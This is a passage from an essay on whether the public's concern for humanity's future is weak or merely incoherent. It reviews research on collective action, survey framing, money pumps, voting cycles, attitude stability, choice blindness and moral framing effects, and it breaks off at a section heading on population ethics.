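Barnett treated falling birth rates, rising emissions and people's preference for money now over money later as signs of weak concern for humanity's future, and Bostrom made a similar point about governments that run up debts. But people with strong concern could behave the same way if they think that acting differently would achieve too little to be worth it.

Suppose someone acts purely for humanity's sake. She will accept a cost *c* only if

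*p* × *V* > *c*

where *V* is the most she would pay to guarantee humanity's survival and *p* is how much she believes her action raises its chance of surviving. If she would give up her entire savings of $200,000 for a guarantee, an action that adds one chance in a billion is worth a fiftieth of a cent to her. She might therefore refuse to cross the road for it. Her refusal shows that *p* × *V* is small, but it does not show that *V* is.

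People seem to know they can do little alone. When Coleman and colleagues asked how much various actors could reduce the risk of extinction, Americans rated governments 5.8 out of 7 on average and typical citizens 3.0. This makes private behaviour a poor test of concern for humanity. Birth rates are a particularly poor test, since they also depend on people's incomes, health and hopes for their own lives.

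Saving for retirement is a better measure of patience than of concern for other people. Barnett could answer that patient people also tend to care more about others, and the survey by Cropper and colleagues gives this some support, since its median respondent discounted money at 20 per cent a year over five years and lives at about 17 per cent. But most of the reasons people gave for preferring present lives were about technology, uncertainty or taking each day as it comes. Also, a person who saves too little for her own old age may still care whether she will be poor.

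Politics is a fairer test, because governments can reduce the risk and voting takes about the same effort whichever party the voter chooses. If voters cared a great deal about humanity's future, politicians would probably compete over it more than they do. Barnett's observation that political debate is nearly all about the living is therefore stronger evidence than his point about birth rates. It is still not decisive, because each party offers a bundle of policies. A voter who wants better protection against pandemics may find that no party offers it, or that the only one that does would also close her local hospital.

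Voters also have to think about what others will do. A country that cuts its emissions alone pays the full cost and changes the climate very little. One would therefore expect emissions to rise if nobody cared, but also if most people cared and did not trust others to join in. Law and colleagues found that Americans underestimate each other's concern, which makes the second explanation more plausible, though they did not test whether correcting the mistake changes what people do.

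Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, ran an experiment in which five players share a pool of 100 units and each can take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next group. Otherwise, all later groups get nothing. Players who hold back end up with fewer units, because later groups can't give them anything in return.

When each player decided alone, the groups almost always destroyed the pool, mainly because a minority took far more than it could sustain. Even if four considerate people take only 8 units each, a fifth who takes 20 brings the total to 52, which is too much for the pool to recover. In that case, an observer who saw only the empty pool would wrongly conclude that the group did not care about the future, although four of its five members did.

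In another version, the players voted on how much to take, and everyone received the median proposal. If the proposals were 8, 8, 8, 8 and 20, each player got 8 and the pool survived. Groups that voted preserved the pool consistently. Voting allowed the majority to restrain the greedy players and reassured those who would hold back only if others did. It failed when the result bound only some of the players.

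The experiment shows that the same amount of concern can lead to opposite outcomes under different rules, but not how much people care about distant generations. The stakes were small, the players knew exactly how to protect the pool, and the people who would benefit were the next participants. Protecting humanity over centuries is more expensive, and nobody is sure what will work.

Some people may also think that the effort is pointless or that it can wait. The preprint *End of world beliefs are common* reports that a third of Americans believe the world will end within their lifetime. Someone who thinks this is inevitable has little reason to save for the next century, even if she wants humanity to reach it. Others expect their descendants to be much richer than they are, and so may not think it selfish to leave them some public debt. Debt is in any case evidence about concern for future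 people's living standards, and a voter can care little about these and still care whether humanity survives.

Caring about the future can be a reason to spend less now. Trammell, in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models people with different levels of patience who pay privately for something that benefits everyone. In the simplest cases, the more patient people spend nothing early on and the less patient people spend nothing later. An observer in the early years would see only the impatient people contributing, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the others didn't care. This probably explains very little of what ordinary households do, but it is another reason not to judge concern by current spending alone.

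### Explaining the gap between words and deeds

Suppose a man tells a pollster that preventing extinction should be society's highest priority, but has never given money or time to it. His concern may be weak. He may have weakness of will, failing to do what he thinks best. He may be facing a collective action problem, where everyone would be better off if all contributed but nobody has enough reason to contribute alone. Or the poll may have overstated his view.

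His behaviour fits all of these explanations, but they make different predictions. If the problem is collective action, he should vote for a tax that everyone has to pay, even though he would never donate the same amount alone. If it is weakness of will, he should believe that his own donation would be worth making, and he might agree to a standing order that starts next year. If his concern is weak, he should reject both the tax and the standing order unless they cost him very little. If the poll was at fault, his enthusiasm should fade once the pollster mentions other uses for the money, such as hospitals.

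There is good evidence that polls exaggerate people's concern for future generations. In one survey, 403 college-educated Americans read two passages, the first of which argued for helping future generations, and then rated their agreement that we should do more for them. The average was 6.0 out of 7. Asked whether they would accept taxes 5 percentage points higher, with no benefit to anyone alive now, they averaged 4.3. That is still slightly above the midpoint, which is surprising for such a large tax increase, but this answer was hypothetical too.

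Participants in the study by Coleman and colleagues ranked preventing extinction sixth of eight issues. The ranking concerned what society should do, so they had no reason to worry that others would not contribute. Ranking extinction higher would also have required no sacrifice from them, so weakness of will cannot explain the result. They may have doubted that society could do much about extinction. Otherwise, the most likely explanation is that they cared about preventing it, but cared more about health care and poverty.

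Some of the apparent gap between what people say and do therefore arises because they answer differently when asked about extinction on its own than when asked about it alongside other priorities. Collective action problems probably explain much of the rest, at least for emissions, where one person or country can achieve little alone. Weakness of will has less support as an explanation, because it means failing to do what you think is worth doing, and few people seem to believe that they personally could do much to prevent extinction.

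Barnett may therefore be right that most people rank humanity's survival below some present needs, but birth rates and household savings are poor evidence for it. A vote on a binding tax to reduce the risk of extinction, with a clear statement of what the money would achieve, would be a much better test. Researchers could repeat the vote at several tax rates to find out how much people would pay if they knew everyone else had to pay too.

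## What coherence requires and whether it matters

Even a carefully worded vote on a tax to help prevent extinction would be hard to interpret if the voters' answers contradicted one another. Whether they do depends on which conditions for coherence we apply. Economists and philosophers use several, and a person can meet some while breaking others.

### Four conditions

A person's ranking of possible futures for humanity is transitive if, whenever they rank A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, they also rank A at least as high as C.

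| Future | How long humanity lasts | Average happiness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 years | 8 |
| B | 200,000 years | 7 |
| C | 300,000 years | 6 |

Ruth wants humanity's future to be both long and happy. When two futures differ by only one point of happiness, she thinks the difference is too slight to matter and picks the longer one. When they differ by two points, she picks the happier one. Suppose future B is longer than future A but one point less happy, and future C is longer than B but one point less happy than B. Ruth prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Each choice sounds sensible, but together they form a cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an everyday example. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference one lump of sugar makes, so when two cups differ by one lump, she prefers the cup with less. But she can taste a difference of two lumps, and then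 she prefers the sweeter cup.

Ruth could care about both things and still avoid circular preferences, as her brother Tom does. He counts every 100,000 years as worth two points of happiness, which gives A a score of 10, B 11 and C 12, so he ranks C first and A last. Anyone who ranks options by adding up scores in this way will avoid circles, however many things go into the score.

A ranking is complete if, for any two futures, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose humanity could stay on earth for a million years with its present languages and religions, or spread through the galaxy and change beyond recognition. A thoughtful person might be unable to rank these futures without being indifferent between them. One test is to improve one future slightly. If she were indifferent, adding one more good year on earth would make her prefer staying. If she still can't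 choose, she has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap. This differs from inconsistency, which would require her to have ranked the two futures in conflicting ways.

Gustafsson nevertheless argues that rational people have complete preferences. Suppose she holds the earthbound future and can swap it for the galactic one, and then swap that for a slightly worse earthbound future. She has no preference against either swap, but together they leave her worse off than when she started. She can protect herself by refusing any first step that might leave her worse off and cannot leave her better off. Gustafsson answers with a longer series of offers in which this caution leads her to pay at the outset. His argument needs more assumptions than his case against circular preferences, including the assumption that a series of choices can be irrational only if at least one of those choices is irrational.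 People can have complete preferences without having considered every possible future, as long as they could rank any two when they came to compare them, much as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum.

Someone can therefore care about both the Welsh language and asteroids and still have a complete ranking. Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, point out that unrelated attitudes like these neither conflict nor support each other. They would reserve "coherent" for attitudes that support each other. But to find out whether someone's concern for humanity contradicts itself, we only need to look for conflict.

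The third condition is that preferences should not depend on wording. The woman who donated to track asteroids did not meet it. A government might say that its shelters would let a tenth of humanity live through a nuclear winter, or that they would leave nine tenths to die. A voter who supports the shelters only under one description shows a framing effect, but her preferences conflict only if she can see that both descriptions are of the same outcome. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, mention the old example of the morning star and the evening star, which are the same object. Someone who doesn't know this can admire one more than the other without contradicting himself.

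Scope sensitivity means responding to how much is at stake. Economists have a precise version, the add-up test. If a donor would pay $50 to protect people in the 22nd century and then another $30 to protect those in the 23rd, she should be willing to pay $80 to protect both. The $30 already reflects that she has less money left, and perhaps that she cares less about the later century, so she need not pay twice as much for two centuries as for one. The test applies only to people who care about the thing that varies. A man who just wants his grandchildren to have company in old age could consistently pay the same amount to protect one century or a hundred.

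### A money pump among three futures

The usual argument against circular preferences, which philosophers call the money pump, is that someone could exploit them. Suppose Ruth controls a fund that can support research towards only one of her three futures, and the fund currently supports A. A lawyer charges $1,000 for each change, which Ruth cares enough to pay. She pays to move the fund from A to B, then from B to C, and then from C back to A. She has spent $3,000 to end up where she began, and since she still prefers B to A, she would pay to go round again.

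She could refuse to pay, but if she wouldn't give up even a cent to have B instead of A, it is hard to see in what sense she prefers B. Gustafsson holds that a rational person who prefers one thing to another will give up at least something small to get it.

If she knows that the lawyer will make exactly three offers, she could also plan ahead by working backwards from the last. Once the fund supported C, she would pay to return to A, so if she moved from B to C, she would end up with A and be $2,000 poorer than if she had stopped at B. She prefers B to A, so she would stop at B. She therefore pays $1,000 to move from A to B and declines any further offers. She has paid once for something she prefers, and nobody has exploited her.

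But the lawyer can change the offers:

1. Ruth can pay $1,000 to keep the fund on A and end the matter.
2. If she declines, she can move the fund to C free of charge, which also ends the matter.
3. If she declines that too, she can move the fund to B free of charge or leave it on A.

Ruth knows all of this in advance. At the last offer she would choose B over A. So at the second offer she is choosing between C and B, and she would take C. Her first choice is therefore between paying $1,000 to keep A and ending up with C. She prefers A even at that price, so she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by declining every offer.

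An earlier paper, *Money Pump with Foresight*, presented a different money pump that works on people who plan ahead, because the exploiter is persistent. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, object that its reasoning assumes people would go on choosing rationally even after making an irrational choice. The lawyer's new offers largely avoid this problem because Ruth accepts the first one and never faces the others.

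Ruth can also defend herself by resolving at the start to decline every offer and sticking to it. This saves her money, but at the last offer she has to turn down B, which she prefers to A and could have for free. Gustafsson rejects this defence because he thinks only the options still open should matter when someone chooses. People who see value in keeping resolutions may disagree with him. Even if they are right, Ruth escapes only by not acting on one of her preferences, which suggests something is wrong with her preferences taken together.

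No lawyer actually sells futures for humanity, but Gustafsson replies that whether someone is rational should not depend on whether she meets an exploiter. Circular preferences could also be expensive without an exploiter. A government that shared Ruth's preferences might cancel one long-term programme for another every few years, compensating the contractors each time, and eventually return to the first one.

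### One person and many

A public can have circular preferences even if none of its members do. Suppose three voters must choose whether humanity should stay on Earth, settle other planets, or live on as minds in computers.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Stay | Settle | Computers |
| Ben | Settle | Computers | Stay |
| Cal | Computers | Stay | Settle |

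Ann wants as little change as possible. Ben wants humanity to last, and thinks staying on one planet is the riskiest choice. Cal wants to reduce suffering and expects life on other planets to be miserable. Each of them has a complete and transitive ranking. But a majority prefers staying to settling (Ann and Cal), a majority prefers settling to computers (Ann and Ben), and a majority prefers computers to staying (Ben and Cal). The majority's preferences run in a circle, a possibility the French mathematician Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

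Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result. If the voters first choose between staying and settling, staying wins but then loses to computers. If they first choose between settling and computers, settling wins but then loses to staying. A critic who saw both results might call these voters confused about the future, when they only disagree with each other.

Averages can mislead in a similar way. The 28-generation average for Americans' moral concern hid many answers near 0 and near 50. When a survey asks two questions, the averages can suggest the opposite of what most respondents think. Suppose three people say how likely extinction is, and how likely it would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Their answers are 2 and 1 per cent, 5 and 50 per cent, and 40 and 30 per cent. The median estimate is 5 per cent and the median threshold is 30 per cent,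 so the "median respondent" would not make preventing extinction the top priority. But nobody gave that pair of answers, and two of the three people think the risk is high enough. Coleman and colleagues avoided this mistake by also comparing each person's estimate with that person's own threshold.

Averages can also hide inconsistency. If half of a population supports the shelters only when the minister mentions survivors, and the other half only when he mentions deaths, support will be 50 per cent either way, even though everyone changes their answer. Kahneman and colleagues warn that a few unusual people can dominate a group's results, and they checked their own data for this. To show that people are incoherent, researchers generally need to ask the same people both questions.

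### Attitudes instead of preferences

Kahneman and colleagues also question whether many survey answers express preferences. They think that people asked about public issues usually report an attitude, meaning how much they like or dislike something, even when they answer in dollars. In one study they discuss, researchers asked separate groups what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that most people picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and that the dollar figure expresses how they feel about that picture, with little regard for the number of birds.

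Kahneman and colleagues support this with a study in which 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum judged 37 public issues. Each visitor used one of four scales: willingness to pay, political support, importance, or the satisfaction of contributing. The issues came out in much the same order on all four scales, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87. This fits the theory, but people with settled preferences would probably also rank the issues similarly on all four scales. A change of context gives stronger evidence. When people priced environmental and health problems separately, 41 per cent of those who gave different amounts offered more for the health problem. When other people had to choose between the two, 66 per cent of the choices went to health. The researchers conclude that people have no single, comprehensive order of attitudes that every method would reveal.

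If they are right, someone who rates extinction 7 out of 7 may be reporting how horrible it is to imagine, and it would be a mistake to expect a higher rating when more future generations are at stake. A father who rates his love for his children 7 out of 7 can give the same answer after another child is born without making an error, but he has to count the children when he buys train tickets. Similarly, people's attitudes may reasonably stay the same when more is at stake, but a government cannot use those attitudes as prices. Kahneman and colleagues accept this and propose that researchers compare new problems with benchmark cases, whose dollar values would reflect both public attitudes and expert judgments about scope and duration.

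Their evidence comes from hypothetical questions, mainly about the environment and about damages in lawsuits, so it is uncertain how far it applies to humanity's survival. Some flat answers about extinction also have a more favourable explanation, because someone who simply wants humanity to continue may have no reason to multiply her answer by the number of people who would live.

### Whether incoherent concern should count

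A critic could use incoherence to dismiss public concern for the future altogether, by arguing as follows:

1. People's judgments about humanity's future conflict.
2. Judgments that conflict cannot all guide the same policy.
3. Judgments that cannot all guide the same policy should not count.
4. So policymakers may ignore people's concern for humanity's future.

Experiments on framing and on population size give step 1 considerable support. Step 2 is also plausible. Fullhart and Martinez (2023), in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, hold that attitudes are coherent if and only if they can all be satisfied together. If voters want the whole budget spent on shelters when the choice is described one way, and none of it when the same choice is described another way, a minister cannot satisfy both preferences.

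The argument fails at step 3. If two timetables give different times for the last train, a traveller can't rely on both, but she still has good reason to think there is a train. The step would also exclude far too much. In a well-known experiment on gambling, many people chose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. If conflicts like this disqualified a concern, policymakers would have to ignore people's interest in money too, and probably their interest in health.

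A more radical response denies that people have any reason to be coherent for its own sake. Kolodny (2005), in *Why be rational*, argues that there is no general reason to do what rationality requires. If there were, people could create reasons merely by forming beliefs. A man who believed without grounds that he ought to hasten humanity's end would gain a reason to do it. One answer is that he could also satisfy the requirement by giving up the belief, but Kolodny denies that every requirement of rationality leaves this choice open. He suggests that the pressure people feel to be coherent comes from what they believe they have reason to do. In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* (2008), he calls it a myth that there are requirements of coherence as such.

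On this view, Ruth should respond to her circular preferences by asking how much length matters compared with happiness. If she tossed a coin and dropped one of the preferences, she would become coherent without understanding the question any better. But Kolodny's argument does not show that circular preferences are harmless. It concerns beliefs and intentions, and it covers only some of the requirements philosophers have proposed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Structural Rationality* explains. Ruth also has an ordinary reason to avoid paying $3,000 for nothing, whether or not coherence matters in itself.

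In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig doubt that this happens much. Their search on money pumps found 107 articles, none of which showed anyone being continually exploited in this way. Of 1,036 articles on people whose preferences reverse when the method of asking changes, only four tested whether people lost anything by the reversals. In those experiments, people soon made fewer reversals or lost less by them. In one, the rate of reversals fell from 33 per cent to below 5 per cent after nine rounds of exploitation. Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for losses does not show that there are none.

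This is less reassuring about humanity's future, because the participants learned by losing money and then getting another turn. A society that chooses badly between long-term futures may not find out for centuries, and it cannot try again if it chooses extinction.

Arkes and colleagues would rather judge people by how well they do in the world, including their health and the accuracy of their beliefs. They cite a study of 125 academics, almost all economists, in which the consistency of people's beliefs about prostate cancer screening did not correlate with their accuracy. They also give an example of apparent inconsistency that is good manners. A polite guest leaves the last apple in the basket but takes one if there are two. He is following a single rule, and looks inconsistent only to someone who ignores what the choice means to him. Someone who seems to change her mind about humanity's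 future may likewise be responding to a difference that the researcher thought irrelevant.

Success in the world is a good test of beliefs about cancer, but it is harder to apply to a choice between a longer future and a happier one, because people disagree about what would count as success. Coherence is one of the few tests left, though a modest one, and it is easier to apply to views about the distant future than to a whole mind. Arkes and colleagues calculate that a person with 3,000 beliefs would have to check 4,498,500 pairs for consistency. They estimate this would take more than six years, though at one second per pair it would take about 156 eight-hour days. Most people have only a handful of views about the distant future and could compare them in an afternoon.

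What policymakers should do about a conflict between preferences depends on which choices it affects. Ruth's preferences among A, B and C are circular, but she may still prefer all three to extinction. If Ann, Ben and Cal also prefer all three to extinction, they would vote unanimously to prevent it, even though they could never settle what should happen afterwards. If a voter would pay $10 a year for protection under one wording and $1,000 under another, her answers don't determine how much the government should spend. But under either wording, she would support a programme that costs her $5 a year and oppose one that costs her $2,000.

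## How stable and consistent the public's moral attitudes are

Habryka doubted that people's concern for humanity's future is coherent because he thought hardly any of the ethics of large populations is coherent. Since the 1960s, political scientists have tested something close to this by asking the same people the same questions years apart. A man who supports foreign aid in one interview and opposes it two years later hasn't necessarily contradicted himself, since he may have learned something in between. But if he then switches back, and can't say why he switched either time, he may never have had an opinion on it.

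### Answers without opinions

Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, concluded that much of the American public had no firm opinion on typical policy questions. He used a study that interviewed the same voters several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. The result would be the same if 6 of the 20 had a firm opinion and the other 14 tossed coins, since about 7 of those 14 would land on the same side twice.

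Converse found that people's first answers predicted their third answers just as accurately as their second answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their first answers should have been worse predictors, because more time had passed. He thought the only plausible explanation was that some people had fixed opinions and the rest answered at random. This explanation fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power, on which fewer than 20 per cent of voters seemed to have a real opinion. It fitted other questions less well, probably because a few people really had changed their minds.

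The same voters hardly changed their party loyalties, and their views on school desegregation were more stable than their views on foreign aid. Converse also found that people who had brought up a subject without prompting gave answers on it that were almost as stable as party loyalty. He therefore described the public as a collection of small "issue publics", each with real opinions about the things its members care about. The people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause probably belong to one.

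### Whether the questions were to blame

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) attributed nearly all of this inconsistency to vague questions. When asked whether the government should do more about housing, a person might think of a bigger budget one year and stricter building rules the next, and give different answers without changing their mind about either.

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, tried to remove this kind of error by averaging several questions on the same subject. Suppose the woman's settled view on government spending is 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the wording of each question raises or lowers her answer at random. One year she answers four questions with 4, 8, 7 and 5, and the next year with 8, 5, 4 and 7. Her answer to the first question has doubled, but her average is 6 both times.

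For a whole population, the correlation between two interviews is

*r* = *V* / (*V* + *E*/*n*)

where *V* is the variance of people's settled views, *E* is the variance of the random error in each answer, and *n* is the number of questions averaged. A correlation of 1 would mean that people's first answers predicted their later ones perfectly, and 0 that they were no guide at all. If *V* is 2 and *E* is 3, one question gives a correlation of 0.40, four give 0.73 and ten give 0.87, although nobody's view has changed.

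Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, object that averaging removes randomness whatever causes it. It would smooth the woman's answers just as well if they varied because she was torn. The researchers therefore compared people who knew where the parties or candidates stood on an issue with people who did not. If vague questions were the only cause of instability, both groups should be about equally unstable, but the people who knew were much steadier. On scales of four questions, mostly about the economy, the correlation between interviews averaged 0.82 for people who placed the two sides correctly on all four issues, and 0.34 for those who did so on none.

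Averaging hardly helped people who never follow politics. This counts against one possible defence of Achen, that a question about public services is vaguer to such people, because averaging should then have helped them most. Freeder and colleagues also found that even informed people tended to have unstable views on an issue when they disagreed with their own party about it. They estimate that only 20 to 40 per cent of Americans have stable views on many policy issues.

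Researchers still disagree. *Static stability and evolving constraint*, which uses American surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, reports surprisingly stable preferences among both more and less sophisticated citizens. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers group people. In one of the surveys that Freeder and colleagues used, the correlation rose only from 0.57 among the fifth of people who knew least about politics in general to 0.67 among the fifth who knew most, but it rose from 0.36 to 0.88 with knowledge of the candidates' positions on the issues in question.

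People's views on some moral issues are also more stable than their views on economic ones. Even people who didn't know the parties' positions on abortion had moderately stable views about it. People can form a view on abortion without expertise, but few have reason to think about who should own a power station.

Researchers also ask whether people's opinions on different issues go together. According to Coppock and Green (2022), ordinary voters' opinions in different policy areas are only weakly correlated. This is poor evidence of incoherence, because someone can oppose abortion and want higher taxes on the rich without any contradiction. Converse himself thought that politicians combine such positions for mundane reasons, such as keeping the support of particular groups. Likewise, a voter whose opinions never change may just be repeating what her party's leaders say, and Dias thinks researchers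 have neglected this possibility.

### Answers drawn from mixed reasons

Zaller and Feldman (1992) offer a third explanation in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. They think most people have reasons on both sides of most issues, and answer survey questions based on whichever come to mind. Recent events and earlier questions in the survey make some reasons easier to recall.

Suppose a man has six equally good reasons to want more public spending and four to want less. If he answers from a single reason picked at random, he will favour more spending 60 per cent of the time. If he is interviewed twice, his answers will match only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), though his reasons have not changed. He looks like one of Converse's coin-tossers, even though he has reasons for his answers. If he considered all ten reasons every time, he would always favour more spending.

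To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 survey that asked several hundred Americans about job guarantees, public services and aid to black Americans, and recorded the thoughts behind their answers. Among people who had to stop and think before answering, about 75 per cent showed some sign of conflict on each issue. One teacher wanted more public services in May because schools were in crisis. A month later, the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

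The order of questions can also bring different reasons to mind. In a Cold War survey, 37 per cent of Americans said they would allow communist reporters into the United States, but 73 per cent said so when the interviewer first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. The earlier question probably reminded people of fairness, so 73 per cent may be closer to what they would have said after thinking about both sides. The large difference may therefore reflect less confusion than it seems to.

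In a later essay, Zaller acknowledged that his theory leaves out some attitudes that are harder to shape, including those of issue publics, the groups of people who care strongly about a particular issue. Someone who lives in a town below a dam, for example, can probably think of reasons to inspect it without being prompted by a survey.

### Defending the opposite view

Most of this research is about policy, and people might hold their moral views more firmly. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested this on 160 people walking through a park. Participants rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half the participants rated statements of broad moral principles, and the rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

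The form was rigged so that when participants turned the page, a slip of paper came off and stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing reversed versions of two statements beside the original ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should forbid this monitoring now appeared to have strongly agreed that the government should permit it. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers.

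Participants noticed 44 per cent of the reversed principles and 50 per cent of the reversed issues, including reversals they only mentioned suspecting afterwards. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one reversal, and Scientific American reports that 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People noticed more reversals when they had chosen a more extreme rating, but they still missed 31 per cent when they had chosen 1 or 9, the most extreme ratings. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general noticed no more reversals than anyone else.

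These people saw what seemed to be their own answers, and few would suspect that the text on a sheet of paper had changed. *Depolarizing American voters* describes two similar experiments on political attitudes. Participants corrected only 12 per cent of the reversals when the researchers used a paper trick, but 41 per cent in the experiment without one. The experiments also differed in other ways, but the paper suggests that people may correct an answer more readily when they can imagine how it went wrong. Many participants may therefore have assumed that they meant what they had apparently marked. This is reasonable up to a point, but someone with a settled view on email surveillance should be able to check the marked answer against that view.

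For *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues ran an online version that 3,106 people completed just before an Argentine presidential election. Participants missed 55 per cent of the reversals. Even when they did not ask to change a reversed answer, they were less confident in it than in their real answers, which suggests that they kept some trace of their original view. But the website had moved each reversed answer close to the middle of the scale, and people may be less sure of mild opinions.

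At the end, the website told participants that their views were closer to those of the candidate they opposed. Only 5 per cent changed how they intended to vote, compared with 3.9 per cent of people whose answers the researchers had not altered, and the difference could easily be due to chance. People could therefore misremember their position on one issue and still be firm about a choice that mattered to them.

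### Judgments without reasons

People can also firmly hold a moral view they can't defend. Haidt, Björklund and Murphy (2000), in *Moral Dumbfounding*, interviewed some 30 students about acts meant to be offensive but harmless. In the best-known story, an adult brother and sister sleep together once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, and keep it secret. Most students condemned them. The interviewer then challenged the students' reasons, for example by pointing out that the sister could not get pregnant. Many gave up their reasons but still condemned the act, and some said they couldn't explain why but just knew it was wrong.

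Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, found that participants tended not to believe that the siblings' behaviour was harmless. Someone who thinks that a brother and sister seriously risk damaging their relationship by sleeping together has a reason to condemn the act, even if an interviewer insists that it turned out well. Other participants appealed to a rule about what siblings may do. When the researchers excluded everyone with reasons like these, very few dumbfounded participants remained.

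Haidt's interviews therefore probably exaggerate how many people have no reasons for their judgments. Lacking a reason also isn't incoherent. Most English speakers can hear that "a red big house" is wrong without being able to state the rule. A student who condemns Julie and Mark contradicts herself only if she also believes that harmless acts are never wrong. The same applies to someone who thinks universal infertility would be a catastrophe but cannot name anyone it would harm.

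### Framing, order and expertise

Framing effects are better evidence of conflicting moral attitudes than a lack of reasons is. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2016) re-examined experiments that critics had used to argue that moral intuitions are unreliable, and estimated that on average about 80 per cent of the judgments did not depend on the framing.

*Valence Framing Effects on Moral Judgments* (McDonald et al., 2021) combined nearly 150 experiments that described the same outcomes either positively, as lives saved, or negatively, as lives lost. The average effect was half a standard deviation, but it fell to about a fifth of a standard deviation when the researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results. If people rated an action on a seven-point scale and their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, the larger effect would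 move the average rating by 0.75 points and the smaller one by about 0.3.

Such averages may understate how many people change their answers, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. Even so, these results do not suggest that wording usually decides what people think is right.

Training in philosophy does not seem to stop the order of cases from affecting people's moral judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and other people pairs of moral cases in different orders. In one pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In the first case, the person can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the second, they can push someone into its path. People who read about pushing first tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly. The order also affected the philosophers'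 judgments and their later support for general principles about when harming someone is permissible.

In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers were no less susceptible to framing and order effects than other academics. This was true even of philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues and of those who said they already had a stable opinion. Making some participants pause and consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effects.

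Order effects can even arise because people want to be consistent. A philosopher who has just condemned pushing someone in front of a trolley to save five people may notice that diverting the trolley also kills one person to save five, and condemn that too. A colleague who considers diverting the trolley first may approve of both. Both philosophers are consistent, but each would probably have reached the other's view if she had seen the cases in the other order.

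### The same disagreements around the world

Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, found that people of different cultures, ages and genders usually have similar philosophical intuitions, with some exceptions. He had expected large differences between groups. He also concluded that irrelevant features of the situation, such as whether something has just disgusted a person, have surprisingly little effect on these intuitions.

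In one large study, researchers described a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens, and asked people in many countries whether anyone there could have free will. Overall, 47 per cent said yes and 53 per cent said no, and the split did not differ significantly between regions of the world.

In another experiment, most people said that nobody in a universe like this could be fully responsible for their actions. But when another group read about Bill, who lives in the same universe and has murdered his wife and children, most of them held him fully responsible. Since the researchers assigned people to the two questions at random, many people would presumably give both answers. Knobe thinks people in very different places feel the same tensions between their intuitions. Framing effects also seem to occur in many cultures.

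A split in opinion can also stay the same while individuals change their answers. If everyone in every country answered the question about free will by tossing a coin, each region would divide about evenly, and would do so again the next year. Knobe's evidence counts against the idea that moral and philosophical judgments are mainly products of local culture. But to find out whether individuals keep the same view, researchers have to interview the same people more than once, as Converse did.

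### Where the generalisation holds

Habryka's generalisation is therefore too strong for familiar moral questions. Many people have fairly steady views on abortion, and most moral judgments seem to stay the same when the question is reworded. The generalisation is more accurate for detailed questions that few people have considered, such as how much a government should spend on deflecting asteroids. Most people have never had to argue about this and know of no party position on it, so their answers are probably unstable, like those to Converse's question about housing and electric power. The judgment that extinction would be bad is much simpler, and probably more stable.

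Interest and knowledge reduce some kinds of incoherence more than others. People who care about an issue, or know where the parties stand on it, tend to give steadier answers over the years. But the public's judgments about vivid cases often conflict with the general principles they hold, and even philosophers who specialise in moral dilemmas can be swayed by how the dilemmas are worded and the order in which they are presented.

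A poll's results can also stay steady when most respondents have no opinion. Suppose 1,000 people say whether they support a new asteroid defence programme. Of these, 300 have a firm opinion, and 240 of them are in favour. The other 700 answer yes or no at random, which adds about 350 supporters and brings total support to about 59 per cent. If the same people were asked again a year later, total support would be much the same, though about 350 of them would have changed their answers.

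It also understates support among people with an opinion, which is 80 per cent. If a government asked everyone twice and counted only those who gave the same answer both times, the figure would rise only to about 64 per cent, because half of the people who answer at random would give the same answer twice by chance.

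## Conflicting judgments about population size and happiness

Few people have ever had to decide whether ten billion happy people would be better than one billion, so if their answers conflict, they may not have thought about the question. But philosophers have thought about it for decades and have found that several principles that each look obvious cannot all be true. Some of the public's inconsistency might therefore remain however long people thought about it.

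### Four views about adding people

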